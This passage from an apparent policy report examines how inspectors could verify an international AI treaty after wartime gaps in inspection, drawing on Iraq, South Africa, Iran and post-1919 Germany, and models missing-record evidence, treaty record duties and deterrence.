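They had no such total for anthrax, which Iraq had made itself. Iraq said it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in 1991. Soil tests could show that somebody had dumped anthrax at a site. But Hans Blix, who led the inspectors in 2003, pointed out that even a good estimate of the amount dumped would not show how much Iraq had originally made.

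AI chips have serial numbers and often a foreign seller, which makes them more like the missiles. Past computation is more like the anthrax, because inspectors may confirm that a state ran a permitted job and still not know how much other work its chips did.

#### A true claim that nobody could confirm

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. When they returned, they found no banned stockpiles but could not resolve the old discrepancies. Blix warned the Security Council against concluding that weapons existed because they were unaccounted for, though he did not rule out the possibility. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

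The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. The group also found that Iraqi scientists had kept quiet about dumping anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces because they feared how his government would react.

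Officials may lie about a record or destroy it for reasons other than hiding a violation. For example, an AI engineer who accidentally erased a week of logs might blame an air raid to avoid punishment. Inspectors who caught the lie could easily mistake it for evidence of a forbidden run.

### South Africa: no designs, but good production records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and began dismantling them in 1990. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA, but did not reveal that some of the uranium had come from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme only in March 1993. By then, officials had destroyed the bomb designs and many other papers, partly to stop the knowledge from spreading.

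South Africa still had the operating records of the plant that had enriched the uranium. Inspectors used them to calculate how much weapons uranium the plant could have made, and compared the result with the amounts in storage and in the plant's waste. They also checked records of uranium moving between the state's nuclear corporation and its weapons manufacturer. The figures did not quite match at first, and it took further work on the records and waste to show that they were consistent.

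South Africa also offered inspectors access to any relevant place at any time. The inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited the former weapons sites and watched workers make two nuclear test shafts unusable. In 1993, the IAEA reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the declared inventory was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued.

South Africa's destroyed papers mattered less than they might have, because they mainly covered how to build bombs, while the surviving ones covered how much uranium the country had. Iraq, by contrast, lacked good records of quantities. It also helped that South Africa's programme was small and that its government wanted the world to believe it.

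A state that wanted to abandon a forbidden AI model after a war could follow South Africa's example by deleting the weights in front of inspectors and keeping the compute logs. The logs would show how much training had taken place, and nobody could steal the deleted weights from the archive. But weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, so the state could still have a second set on another disk.

### How suspicious is a missing record?

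Suppose inspectors need one record that would reveal whether a state broke an AI treaty during the war. Before looking for it, they think there is a 10% chance that the state cheated. The war destroys the record with probability q, whether or not the state is guilty. If the record survives the war, a guilty state destroys it with probability d, while an innocent state keeps it.

The record is then missing with probability q for an innocent state and q + (1 − q)d for a guilty one. If v is the chance of cheating that inspectors assumed at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a state with a missing record cheated:

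P(cheated | missing) = v[q + (1 − q)d] ÷ {v[q + (1 − q)d] + (1 − v)q}

The effect is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary states, of which 100 are guilty. The table assumes that d is 80%.

| Chance that war destroys the record (q) | Innocent states with no record | Guilty states with no record | Chance that a state with no record cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 82 | 48% |
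| 30% | 270 | 86 | 24% |
| 60% | 540 | 92 | 15% |

A missing record is strong evidence of cheating when there has been almost no fighting. At q = 30%, however, it raises the probability of cheating from 10% to only 24%, so about three-quarters of the states with missing records are innocent. The evidence is even weaker if innocent states also lose records through carelessness or fear, as Iraq's history suggests they can.

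All these percentages depend on the starting estimate. If inspectors had caught the state hiding an archive, as UNSCOM caught Iraq, their starting estimate might be 40%. With q at 30%, a missing record would then raise it to 66%.

#### What the remains can add

Inspectors can learn more from how a record disappeared. Suppose q = 30%, a strike that destroys a storage unit leaves identifiable remains 80% of the time, and a guilty state that removes a unit leaves none.

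Of the 270 innocent states with missing records, 54 would have no remains to show. Of the 86 guilty ones, 62 would have none: the 56 that removed the unit and six of the 30 that lost it in the war. A state with neither records nor remains therefore has a 53% chance of having cheated (62 out of 116). If inspectors find remains, the chance falls back to 10%, because only the war could have caused the loss.

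The absence of the Karaj unit from the debris worried inspectors more than burnt electronics would have. But a guilty state that knows inspectors look for remains could easily smash the unit and leave the pieces in a bombed building, so finding them should not fully restore confidence.

The pattern of losses also matters. A fire that destroys 500 days of logs gives little reason to suspect any particular day. But if the only logs missing are those for the fortnight when satellite images show the site running hot, coincidence is much less likely.

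### Presuming a violation

A treaty could avoid these calculations by treating missing records as proof of a violation unless the state shows otherwise. The main argument for this rule is that the state controls the archive, so if it gets the benefit of the doubt whenever records disappear, a guilty state does best by destroying them. Some courts address the same problem by letting a judge or jury assume that evidence was unfavourable to the party that deliberately destroyed it.

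The presumption also puts the burden on the side best able to preserve the evidence. An American diplomat made a similar argument to the IAEA's board in September 2021, three days after Iran had agreed to let inspectors service the monitoring equipment. He urged Iran to keep to that agreement and said the "onus must be on Tehran to do its part", according to Davenport.

The rule becomes less fair the more the war destroys. At q = 1%, it would catch 80 guilty states and wrongly condemn nine innocent ones, while at q = 30% it would catch 86 and wrongly condemn 270. Courts that penalise the loss of evidence usually ask whether the party destroyed it deliberately, which inspectors can't easily establish after a war.

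#### Bombing the archive

The presumption also gives the enemy a reason to attack the records. A single strike on the archive could cause an innocent rival to be judged a treaty violator and perhaps provide a pretext for sanctions or another war. Deliberate strikes would also undermine the presumption, because they raise q and make missing records weaker evidence of guilt. If q rose from 30% to 60%, the presumption would catch six more guilty states and condemn 270 more innocent ones.

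Iran has made a similar complaint about its nuclear sites. In November 2026, its ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption of monitoring would amount to "blaming the victim rather than the aggressor", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The complaint has some force, since the IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. By November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

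Some of what inspectors are missing is due to Iran's own decisions rather than the strikes. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras three years before the June 2025 strikes, and since then it has refused access to sites that the strikes did not hit. A presumption of violation would be easier to justify for those decisions than for what the bombs destroyed.

### Ways to protect an innocent state

#### Copies and scattered records

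A second copy in neutral hands greatly reduces the harm that one strike can do. Suppose the inspected state can't reach this copy, but it also has an independent 30% chance of being destroyed. An innocent state would then lose both copies 9% of the time, so the presumption would wrongly condemn 81 states instead of 270. A guilty state would leave inspectors with nothing 26% of the time instead of 86%. These figures assume that one bombing campaign can't reach both copies.

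Some records are too secret to leave the country, but the state can still arrange them so that no single strike destroys the records of a whole period. It could scatter each fortnight's hourly logs at random across hundreds of disks instead of storing them all on one. If the war destroyed 30% of those disks, records would survive for about 244 of the 348 hours in the worked example's forbidden run. To lose all 348, a cheat would have to destroy nearly the entire archive. The state would need to choose the arrangement with a public random number, so that it could not put the incriminating hours on a few disks.

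#### Prompt notice of loss

A state should also have to report a loss before it learns what other evidence exists. Iran's safeguards agreement already requires a special report on nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In November 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it owed this report "without delay". Iran replied the following February that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By November 2026, Iran had still provided no information on the bombed sites.

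One difficulty is that a state at war has good reason not to disclose which strikes succeeded, because that information is useful to the attacker. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the IAEA's request to inspect the bombed sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked.

For AI records, a commitment could solve this problem. The state would list the lost records, with the time and place of the strike, and include the list in that day's log. Only the log's hash would go to the outside witnesses. The enemy would learn nothing until the state revealed the list after the war, and the state could not later add other records that it wanted to hide. A guilty state might still exaggerate its losses after a real strike, so states should keep the damaged disks for inspectors to compare with the list.

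#### Losses caused by the accuser

The treaty could also prevent a state from relying on a loss of records that it caused. If the rival bombed the archive, for example, it could not then cite the missing records as proof of a violation. International law has a precedent in the Chorzów Factory case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a party can't blame another for failing to perform an obligation if the first party's own illegal act prevented the performance.

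This exception needs limits, because a guilty state could put its archive next to an air-defence battery and hope the archive is destroyed in a strike. Before the break, the two sides could agree on archive sites well away from military targets, and apply the exception only to records at those sites. Attackers usually keep records of what they hit, which could help settle disputes about the cause of a loss, though a state that had deliberately bombed an archive might not hand them over.

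An exception of this kind settles who is to blame, but it doesn't recover the lost information. Even if Iran's rivals accepted that the bombing had kept inspectors from tracking the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, they would still want to know where it is. After a war over AI, inspectors might similarly have to clear a state of destroying its records while admitting that they don't know whether it trained a forbidden model.

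## Treaty duties to declare and keep historical records

Inspectors who return after a war are in a much stronger position if a treaty already specifies what records the state must keep, for how long, and when it must hand them over. No treaty does this for AI. Agreements on chemical, nuclear and biological weapons contain similar duties, some covering activities as far back as 1946, but they mostly depend on inspections or reports continuing without a long interruption.

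### What existing agreements require

| Agreement | Past that a state declares | How long it keeps records | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Production sites and transfers since 1946 | The article on declarations sets no period | International inspectors |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements | None, since the first report covers the stock on one date | At least five years | The IAEA |
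| Biological Weapons Convention | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | No period | Nobody |
| Proposed fissile material treaty | Disputed | Undecided | Undecided, probably the IAEA |

#### Chemical weapons

*Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, requires a state to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining. The state must also declare every production facility it has had since 1 January 1946 and any transfers of chemical weapons since then. It may leave out weapons it buried on its territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

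The convention's Verification Annex, also published by the OPCW, requires a state without full information about transfers between 1946 and 1970 to declare whatever it still has and explain why the rest is missing. The annex makes no such allowance for later transfers, and it doesn't require states to declare transfers of a tonne or less of any one chemical per year. An AI treaty could similarly accept incomplete records for training runs from before developers kept good logs, and exempt small runs.

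The annex also lets inspectors leave a sealed container of photographs, plans and other information at each site for use on later visits. This is a small sealed archive, though it holds the inspectors' papers rather than the state's.

At the end of 1999, more than two and a half years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, almost 30% of initial declarations were still outstanding, according to the OPCW. Many of these concerned civilian industry, so a late declaration did not necessarily mean that a state was hiding weapons. Syria, a more worrying case, joined in 2013 during its civil war and repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found gaps. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors visited sites that Syria had never declared and found that some places on their route had been looted or bombed.

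#### Nuclear material

The IAEA negotiates safeguards agreements with individual states from a common model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state's first report lists all nuclear material covered by the agreement as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state doesn't have to explain how it obtained the material. It then reports every change, and inspectors may compare those reports with each plant's own accounts and operating records.

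The state keeps these records for at least five years. That is reasonable when inspectors visit regularly, but during a six-year war, a state could lawfully destroy the first year's records before inspectors returned.

The model also requires operators to record what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss. The same requirement would be useful for AI archives, because an investigation made at the time is usually better evidence than an explanation written after the war. Most countries have complied routinely. In the most serious failures, North Korea's first report was false, and Iran has not supplied the special report it owes on its bombed sites.

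#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members instead exchange annual forms. They agreed on these forms at a review conference in 1986 and revised them at two later ones (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *History and operation of the confidence-building measures*, 2022). Form F covers past offensive and defensive research programmes. On a cover page, a state can tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare" (*BWC confidence building measures*). States can publish their forms or restrict them to other members (UNODA, *Confidence Building Measures*).

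Members submitted 113 returns in 2024, up from 106 the year before, but the convention now has 189 members (CBW Events (2025)). The returns can also be incomplete. Russia used Form F in 1992 to admit that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, but the United States has long complained that Russia never properly documented what happened to the programme.

#### Fissile material

Since 1993, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They have made little progress, partly because they disagree about whether it should cover existing stocks. Pakistan wants them included, arguing that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage. The United States proposed a draft in 2006 that left them out.

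A treaty that doesn't require states to declare past production is easier to accept but harder to verify. If inspectors later find undeclared plutonium, the state can say it made the plutonium before the treaty. Negotiators of an AI treaty will face the same problem with existing models. Unless states commit to a record of the models they already have, a state caught with a forbidden model can claim it finished training the model before the treaty took effect.

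### Whether these duties survive a war

War does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between enemies, according to Article 3 of the 2011 draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote the draft. Under Article 4, if a treaty has its own rules for wartime, those rules apply. For other treaties, lawyers have to consider the subject matter, the number of parties, and the scale and length of the conflict.

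The commission lists 12 kinds of treaty that are likely to continue wholly or partly during a war. The list includes treaties on human rights, borders and the conduct of war, but not arms control. Although the list is only indicative, the parties to a two-country AI treaty with no wartime clause could easily dispute whether it still applied during a war.

Under two other articles, a state acting in lawful self-defence may suspend provisions that are incompatible with defending itself, and a state may sometimes suspend one part of a treaty while the rest stays in force. A government could plausibly argue that enemy inspectors in a military data centre would interfere with its defence, but it would struggle to argue the same about publishing a 32-byte hash once a day. The treaty should therefore put the duty to admit inspectors and the duty to publish hashes in separate articles.

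The draft articles are not binding, and a treaty can be much more explicit. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace is concluded. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines has a similar rule. It has no provision for suspension, but in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban while it fought Russia. An AI treaty should therefore rule out suspending the record-keeping duties as well as withdrawing from them.

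Safeguards agreements last only as long as a state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it can leave with three months' notice. Under an AI treaty, the duty to preserve records made before withdrawal should continue afterwards. Otherwise, a state that had violated the treaty could withdraw and lawfully destroy the evidence.

Even a rule that remains in force may not produce any information. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2025) points out that both countries promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits but stopped all verification. The treaty expired in February 2026, before either side resumed inspections.

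Safeguards in Ukraine held up better. The IAEA lost automatic data from monitoring equipment at Chernobyl after Russian troops seized the site in 2022, then restored the link that spring. Ukraine wanted the inspectors there, which suggests that states are most likely to keep meeting record duties when they expect the records to help them. Daily hashes could help an innocent state by protecting it from accusations that it had invented its records later.

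IAEA safeguards offer a compromise between full access and none. If unusual circumstances force a state to restrict inspectors, it must promptly arrange with the IAEA how the agency can still do its work. An AI treaty could set out those arrangements before any war, while both sides are still talking.

### What an AI clause would need

The clause should start with a baseline declaration. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would list its AI chips by serial number and commit cryptographically to every model it already has above an agreed size. It could hide how many models it has by adding empty entries to the tree, as in the North Korean map. After the war, inspectors could compare a suspicious model with the committed ones, and the state couldn't claim that a model missing from them predated the declaration.

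The baseline must also stay current, because wars often start without warning. Safeguards agreements give a state 30 days after the end of the month in which a change occurs to report it. On that schedule, chips delivered on 1 March might not be reported until 30 April, and a single delivery could easily include the 580 chips that the forbidden run needs. Making a cryptographic commitment to the updated chip register every day would close this gap without disclosing where the chips are.

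The clause should then name the records it covers. "All relevant information" would invite a dispute after the war. A better list would include:

- the hourly status of every registered chip, including idle chips
- training checkpoints, ordered data, code and the other material needed for replay
- power readings and the condition of the seals on meters
- deliveries, sales, repairs and losses of chips
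- changes to the archive, such as deletions required by privacy law.

The retention period should depend on when inspectors return. A state could keep each record for ten years or until five years after inspections resume, whichever is later. Inspectors would then have at least five years to go back to old evidence, however long the war lasted. States might reasonably ask to discard the bulky traffic records sooner, once inspectors have finished with them.

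To cover losses, the clause could borrow from the special reports in safeguards agreements and from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a state to report immediately any event that may affect monitoring equipment. In wartime, the hashed daily list of losses described earlier could serve as the report. The treaty should also specify in advance whether inspectors may presume a violation when records are missing.

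States would continue to publish hashes throughout the hostilities. The clause should specify the official chain, the random beacon, the witnesses and at least two ways to send the daily value. It should also allow late publication, so that a state doesn't break the treaty merely by losing its communications for a week.

Finally, the clause needs a date for reopening the records. Inspectors might return 60 days after a ceasefire, or three years after they left if the fighting hasn't stopped. In the second case, both sides would probably accept only neutral inspectors, perhaps at a few sites far from the front. A date wouldn't force a government to admit inspectors, but without one the government could postpone access indefinitely while claiming to observe the treaty.

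### Draft agreements and domestic law

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. The proposal relies on computation thresholds and chip tracking, so it would provide much of the baseline a wartime clause needs.

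The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is further along politically but much less useful for this purpose. It requires governments to ensure that risks and impacts are documented, and each member must report to the others within two years of joining. It doesn't limit computation, provide for foreign inspectors or set a fixed retention period, and it excludes national defence. Neither text was designed to check wartime records after a long absence.

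Domestic laws are more specific about retention. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training process, including the computation used and the sources of the data. If a developer outside the EU appoints a representative there, that representative must keep the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The act also requires automatic logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, although that duty does not apply yet. In California, large developers that remove sensitive details from published safety documents must keep the full versions for five years. China's cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months.

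A six-month rule would be nearly useless after the 500-day break. By the time inspectors returned, a company could lawfully have deleted the logs from roughly the first 317 days. Ten years would be long enough, but the European rule has other gaps from a foreign inspector's point of view:

- It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- The duty to document a general-purpose model begins when a developer markets it, so a secret government model may have no file.
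- The documents go to European authorities, which have to protect their confidentiality.
- Developers don't have to publish hashes, so a rival could suspect that they rewrote the files.

A government can also amend its own laws during a war, or order a company to ignore them. Domestic records might still help if a treaty required the state to preserve them and commit to their contents. A false version would be harder to hide than in records made only for inspectors, because a company that uses the same documents to satisfy regulators and customers would have to keep more people from noticing it.

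### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China are the obvious first parties to an AI treaty, but their talks are at an early stage. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington initially did not issue a similar statement. In September, both governments agreed to hold a dialogue by November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

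After that summit, President Trump said the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing technology, but the same attitude would make it hard to let Chinese inspectors examine American training records.

By mid-November, the incident channel was still not operational, and officials mostly relied on direct contact between senior figures, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

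US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. A spoken understanding may influence military planning, but it gives inspectors no definition or record to check.

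Chip policy may make later verification harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own. If that continues, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of China's chips, and a chip register will depend more on China's own declarations.

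An incident channel requires much less verification than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already verify some agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, if they accept the danger of misuse. They consider rules for data-centre computation unverifiable today, but think states could verify them after five years of serious effort. If the two governments agreed on a training limit soon, they would probably have to rely heavily on declarations and satellite images during a transitional period.

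In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Joint work on an archive format or a reference training run could be a practical first step, since neither would require a government to reveal its best model.

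### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

A government could also make a promise on its own and help outsiders check it. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic approach. Patton and Podvig describe a way to verify such one-sided promises, which they call demonstrative verification. The state makes a clear commitment, publishes a detailed procedure for testing it, and uses tools anyone can access, especially commercial satellites.

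In the main example, a country has 300 missile silos and promises to put missiles in no more than 100. It publishes the locations of all 300, together with hashed entries for 200 silos that it says are empty. Every six months, a public random number selects two entries for the country to open. The country then demonstrates, in view of satellites, that one of those two silos is empty. The draw takes place only a day before the demonstration, which leaves too little time to remove a missile.

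Suppose the country secretly keeps 150 missiles deployed. If 50 of its 200 entries are for loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25% chance of selecting one, and ten demonstrations over five years have a 94% chance of selecting at least one. To keep the loaded silos off the list, the country could instead list 50 of the empty silos twice. Patton and Podvig draw two entries at a time to catch duplicates, but the chance that both are for the same silo is only about 0.25% each time. The chip register described earlier avoids this problem because every chip has its own fixed place in the tree.

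AI development is harder to demonstrate because satellite images can't show what a chip is calculating. A state could voluntarily publish daily hashes of its records and reveal the entries for a random selection of chip-hours every six months, but without trusted meters or a way to replay the computations, outsiders couldn't tell whether the entries were true.

Chips in storage are a better candidate. For nuclear weapons, Patton and Podvig suggest placing barriers outside a storage site, along with metal containers or reflectors that radar satellites can easily recognise. A state could do the same at a warehouse of unused AI chips. If the barriers stayed in place throughout the war, that would support the state's claim that nobody had removed the chips. Observers would have to count the chips before the doors closed and check that the site had no tunnels and no power supply large enough to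 run them. This would also reveal the chips' location to the enemy, so the state might prefer to store them in a neutral country.

A state can easily stop voluntary measures, and it chooses what to reveal. The value of these measures depends partly on what outsiders can learn from other sources. Because US military budgets and planning are relatively open, Patton and Podvig are confident that the United States kept its unilateral 1991 promise to remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships. They are less confident that Russia kept its matching promise. Similarly, the same published hashes might be more convincing from a country where journalists, legislators and former employees could expose a hidden AI training run.

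## Whether later inspection deters cheating during hostilities

A government that considers training a forbidden model during a war knows that inspectors may examine its records afterwards. That prospect will deter it only if it believes that the inspectors will return, that they will find the violation, that a penalty will follow, and that the penalty will outweigh the gain. Research on AI verification has concentrated on finding violations, but the history of arms control suggests that the other three premises are weaker.

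### How delay weakens the threat

Let G be what a state gains by cheating, in arbitrary units. Let q be the chance that inspection ever happens, p the chance that inspectors then detect the violation, d a discount for the delay, and L the state's loss if they do. A state that weighs these coldly will cheat if

G > q × p × d × L

If q = 0.4, p = 0.8, d = 0.75 and L = 10, the expected loss is 2.4, so cheating is worthwhile for any gain above 2.4. The value of d assumes that the penalty is two years away and matters about 13% less to the government for each year of delay. If inspection were certain and immediate, the expected loss would be 8. For the wartime threat to be as strong, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 33.

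L also depends on how likely other countries are to punish the state. If they do so only half the time, L falls to 5 and the expected loss falls to 1.2.

The value of p depends on how the state cheats. An 80% chance of detection may be reasonable for a false log at a declared site, where random checks work well. If the same run at a hidden site has a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss there is only 0.6, so a careful cheat will choose the hidden site.

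#### When cheating helps the state win

So far q has been fixed, but a state that wins the war can refuse inspectors. Suppose it always refuses after a victory and otherwise has a 50% chance of having to let them in. If it has a 20% chance of winning without cheating, q is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as before. Suppose also that victory is worth 10 units, the same size as the penalty. Each ten percentage points that cheating adds to the chance of winning is then worth one unit.

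| Added chance of winning | Gain from cheating | q | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 0.35 | 2.1 | No |
| 20 points | 2 | 0.30 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 30 points | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 60 points | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 | Yes |

Cheating breaks even when it adds about 18 points. That threshold would be 24 points if q stayed at 0.4, so the cheat's chance of escaping inspection by winning makes a noticeable difference. The value of victory matters more, because the threshold falls to about seven points if victory is worth 30 units. Later inspection is therefore least likely to deter cheating when the forbidden model would be most useful.

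### Germany under inspection after 1919

The Versailles Treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks or poison gas. The clauses in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at Germany's expense. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, describes what happened when those inspections stopped and later resumed.

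In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the industrial Ruhr region because Germany had missed reparations payments. Germany refused to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. Inspections stopped for almost two years, apart from a handful of visits.

The Allies gave Germany an ultimatum in May 1924, and Germany agreed on the last possible day to let inspections resume. By then a new French government was more conciliatory toward Germany, and the two sides were close to agreeing the Dawes plan, which eased Germany's reparations payments. Germany therefore had something to gain from readmitting the inspectors.

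The new inspection began that September, and the inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that Germany had revived its banned General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had not converted numerous arms factories to civilian use. Burns and Urquidi conclude from German documents that the inspectors missed many details in this period but no important violations. The inspectors had done less well before the interruption. The German army's secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, which began by 1921, became public only in 1926.

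#### The penalty

The Allies were due to withdraw their troops from the northern Rhineland in January 1925 but stayed because of the violations. Britain was willing to leave once Germany had made enough progress, while France wanted complete compliance. Partly because of this disagreement, the Allies took until June to send Germany a detailed list of 13 violations.

The pressure had some effect. In October, the arms manufacturer Krupp began demolishing its large gun-making plants, and by November the Allies' military committee considered only three points unresolved. The last troops left the northern zone in January 1926 with those points still open. A year later, the Allies dissolved the inspection commission, although Germany was still breaking the treaty.

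Marshal Foch, the French head of the military committee, announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* said at the time that this was untrue and that Foch knew it. According to *Germany's Obligations*, a 1933 newspaper report, vital parts of the inspectors' findings stayed secret until a Belgian senator had them published. In March 1935, Hitler openly rejected the limits on Germany's army and air force. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement with him that in effect cancelled the treaty's naval limits as well.

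Inspection did not stop German violations, and Burns and Urquidi report that secret rearmament increased between 1923 and 1927. Nobody can know how much more Germany would have rearmed if it had expected no inspectors. The Allies were weaker at punishing violations than at detecting them. *German Disarmament After World War I*, a study of the inspections, also treats the Allies' conflicting priorities as a central lesson. The Allies had advantages that a party to an AI treaty might lack, since they had won the war and already had troops on German soil.

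### What happens after detection

Before most modern arms treaties existed, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in the article "After Detection—What?" (1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises that article and tests its argument against later events.

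Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought economic and political sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might put other policies ahead of punishing an old offence. A country that had just made peace would have a particularly strong reason to let the matter drop, since accusing its former enemy could restart the war.

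Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming the weapons tests it had given up. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If inspectors detect 80% of violations and the response merely cancels the gain, the cheat loses nothing when caught and keeps its gain in the other 20% of cases. Only a punitive response, such as a military build-up that leaves the cheat worse off, can make cheating a bad bet. A punitive response also requires what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

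With AI, even restoration could be difficult, because a country that learns of a forbidden training run after 500 days can resume its own training but can't recover the lost time.

Roberts found that governments had many more ways to respond to violations in 2001 than in 1961, including inspection agencies and better-targeted sanctions. Even so, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance, except after a change of regime. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's decisions in the 1990s, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

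Roberts also noticed that countries rarely punish a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea, as did East Asian governments in Iraq. Some governments may dispute the evidence because that is easier than acting on it. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons, but many friendly governments concluded that they couldn't rely on American evidence. Neutral governments would have even more reason to doubt an accusation from a country that had recently been at war with the accused.

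### Certainty and speed

Criminologists have studied deterrence for much longer than arms-control experts have. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that punishment works best when it is certain and prompt. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime better than the severity of the sentence does. He found much less evidence about the effect of prompt punishment.

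In 2004, Hawaii began a programme called HOPE that combined certain and swift punishment. Judges sent people on probation to jail for a few days almost as soon as they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomised trial, people in the programme were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. But a later trial in four other states found little difference in new arrests.

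Certainty also matters more than speed in the model. Doubling q from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the expected loss from 2.4 to 4.8, whereas removing the delay entirely raises it only to 3.2. Negotiators should therefore accept a later inspection if that makes it much more likely to happen. Doubling the penalty has the same effect in the model as doubling q, but the research suggests that real offenders respond less to severity than to certainty, so heavy penalties probably deter less than the model predicts.

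These comparisons are limited because a government has lawyers and intelligence analysts to advise it, while many crimes are impulsive. But leaders who are losing a war may care as little about the distant future as burglars do.

### Cheats who want to stay hidden

Cryptographers have a precise model of a party that will cheat only if exposure is unlikely. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider people who want to compute something together without showing one another their data. Older methods assumed either that everyone followed the rules or that some would cheat whatever the risk of exposure, and protecting against such cheats took too much computation for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell's "covert adversary" is willing to break the rules but weighs the benefit against the risk of exposure.

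Their method detects any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε, which they call the deterrence factor. In the simplest version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the calculation. The other party opens one at random to check it, and both then use the unopened copy. A party that tampers with one copy has a 50% chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

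*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies this model to rival states. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret fails the first time inspectors notice, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again after every failure. The verifier can therefore use several imperfect checks instead of making cheating physically impossible.

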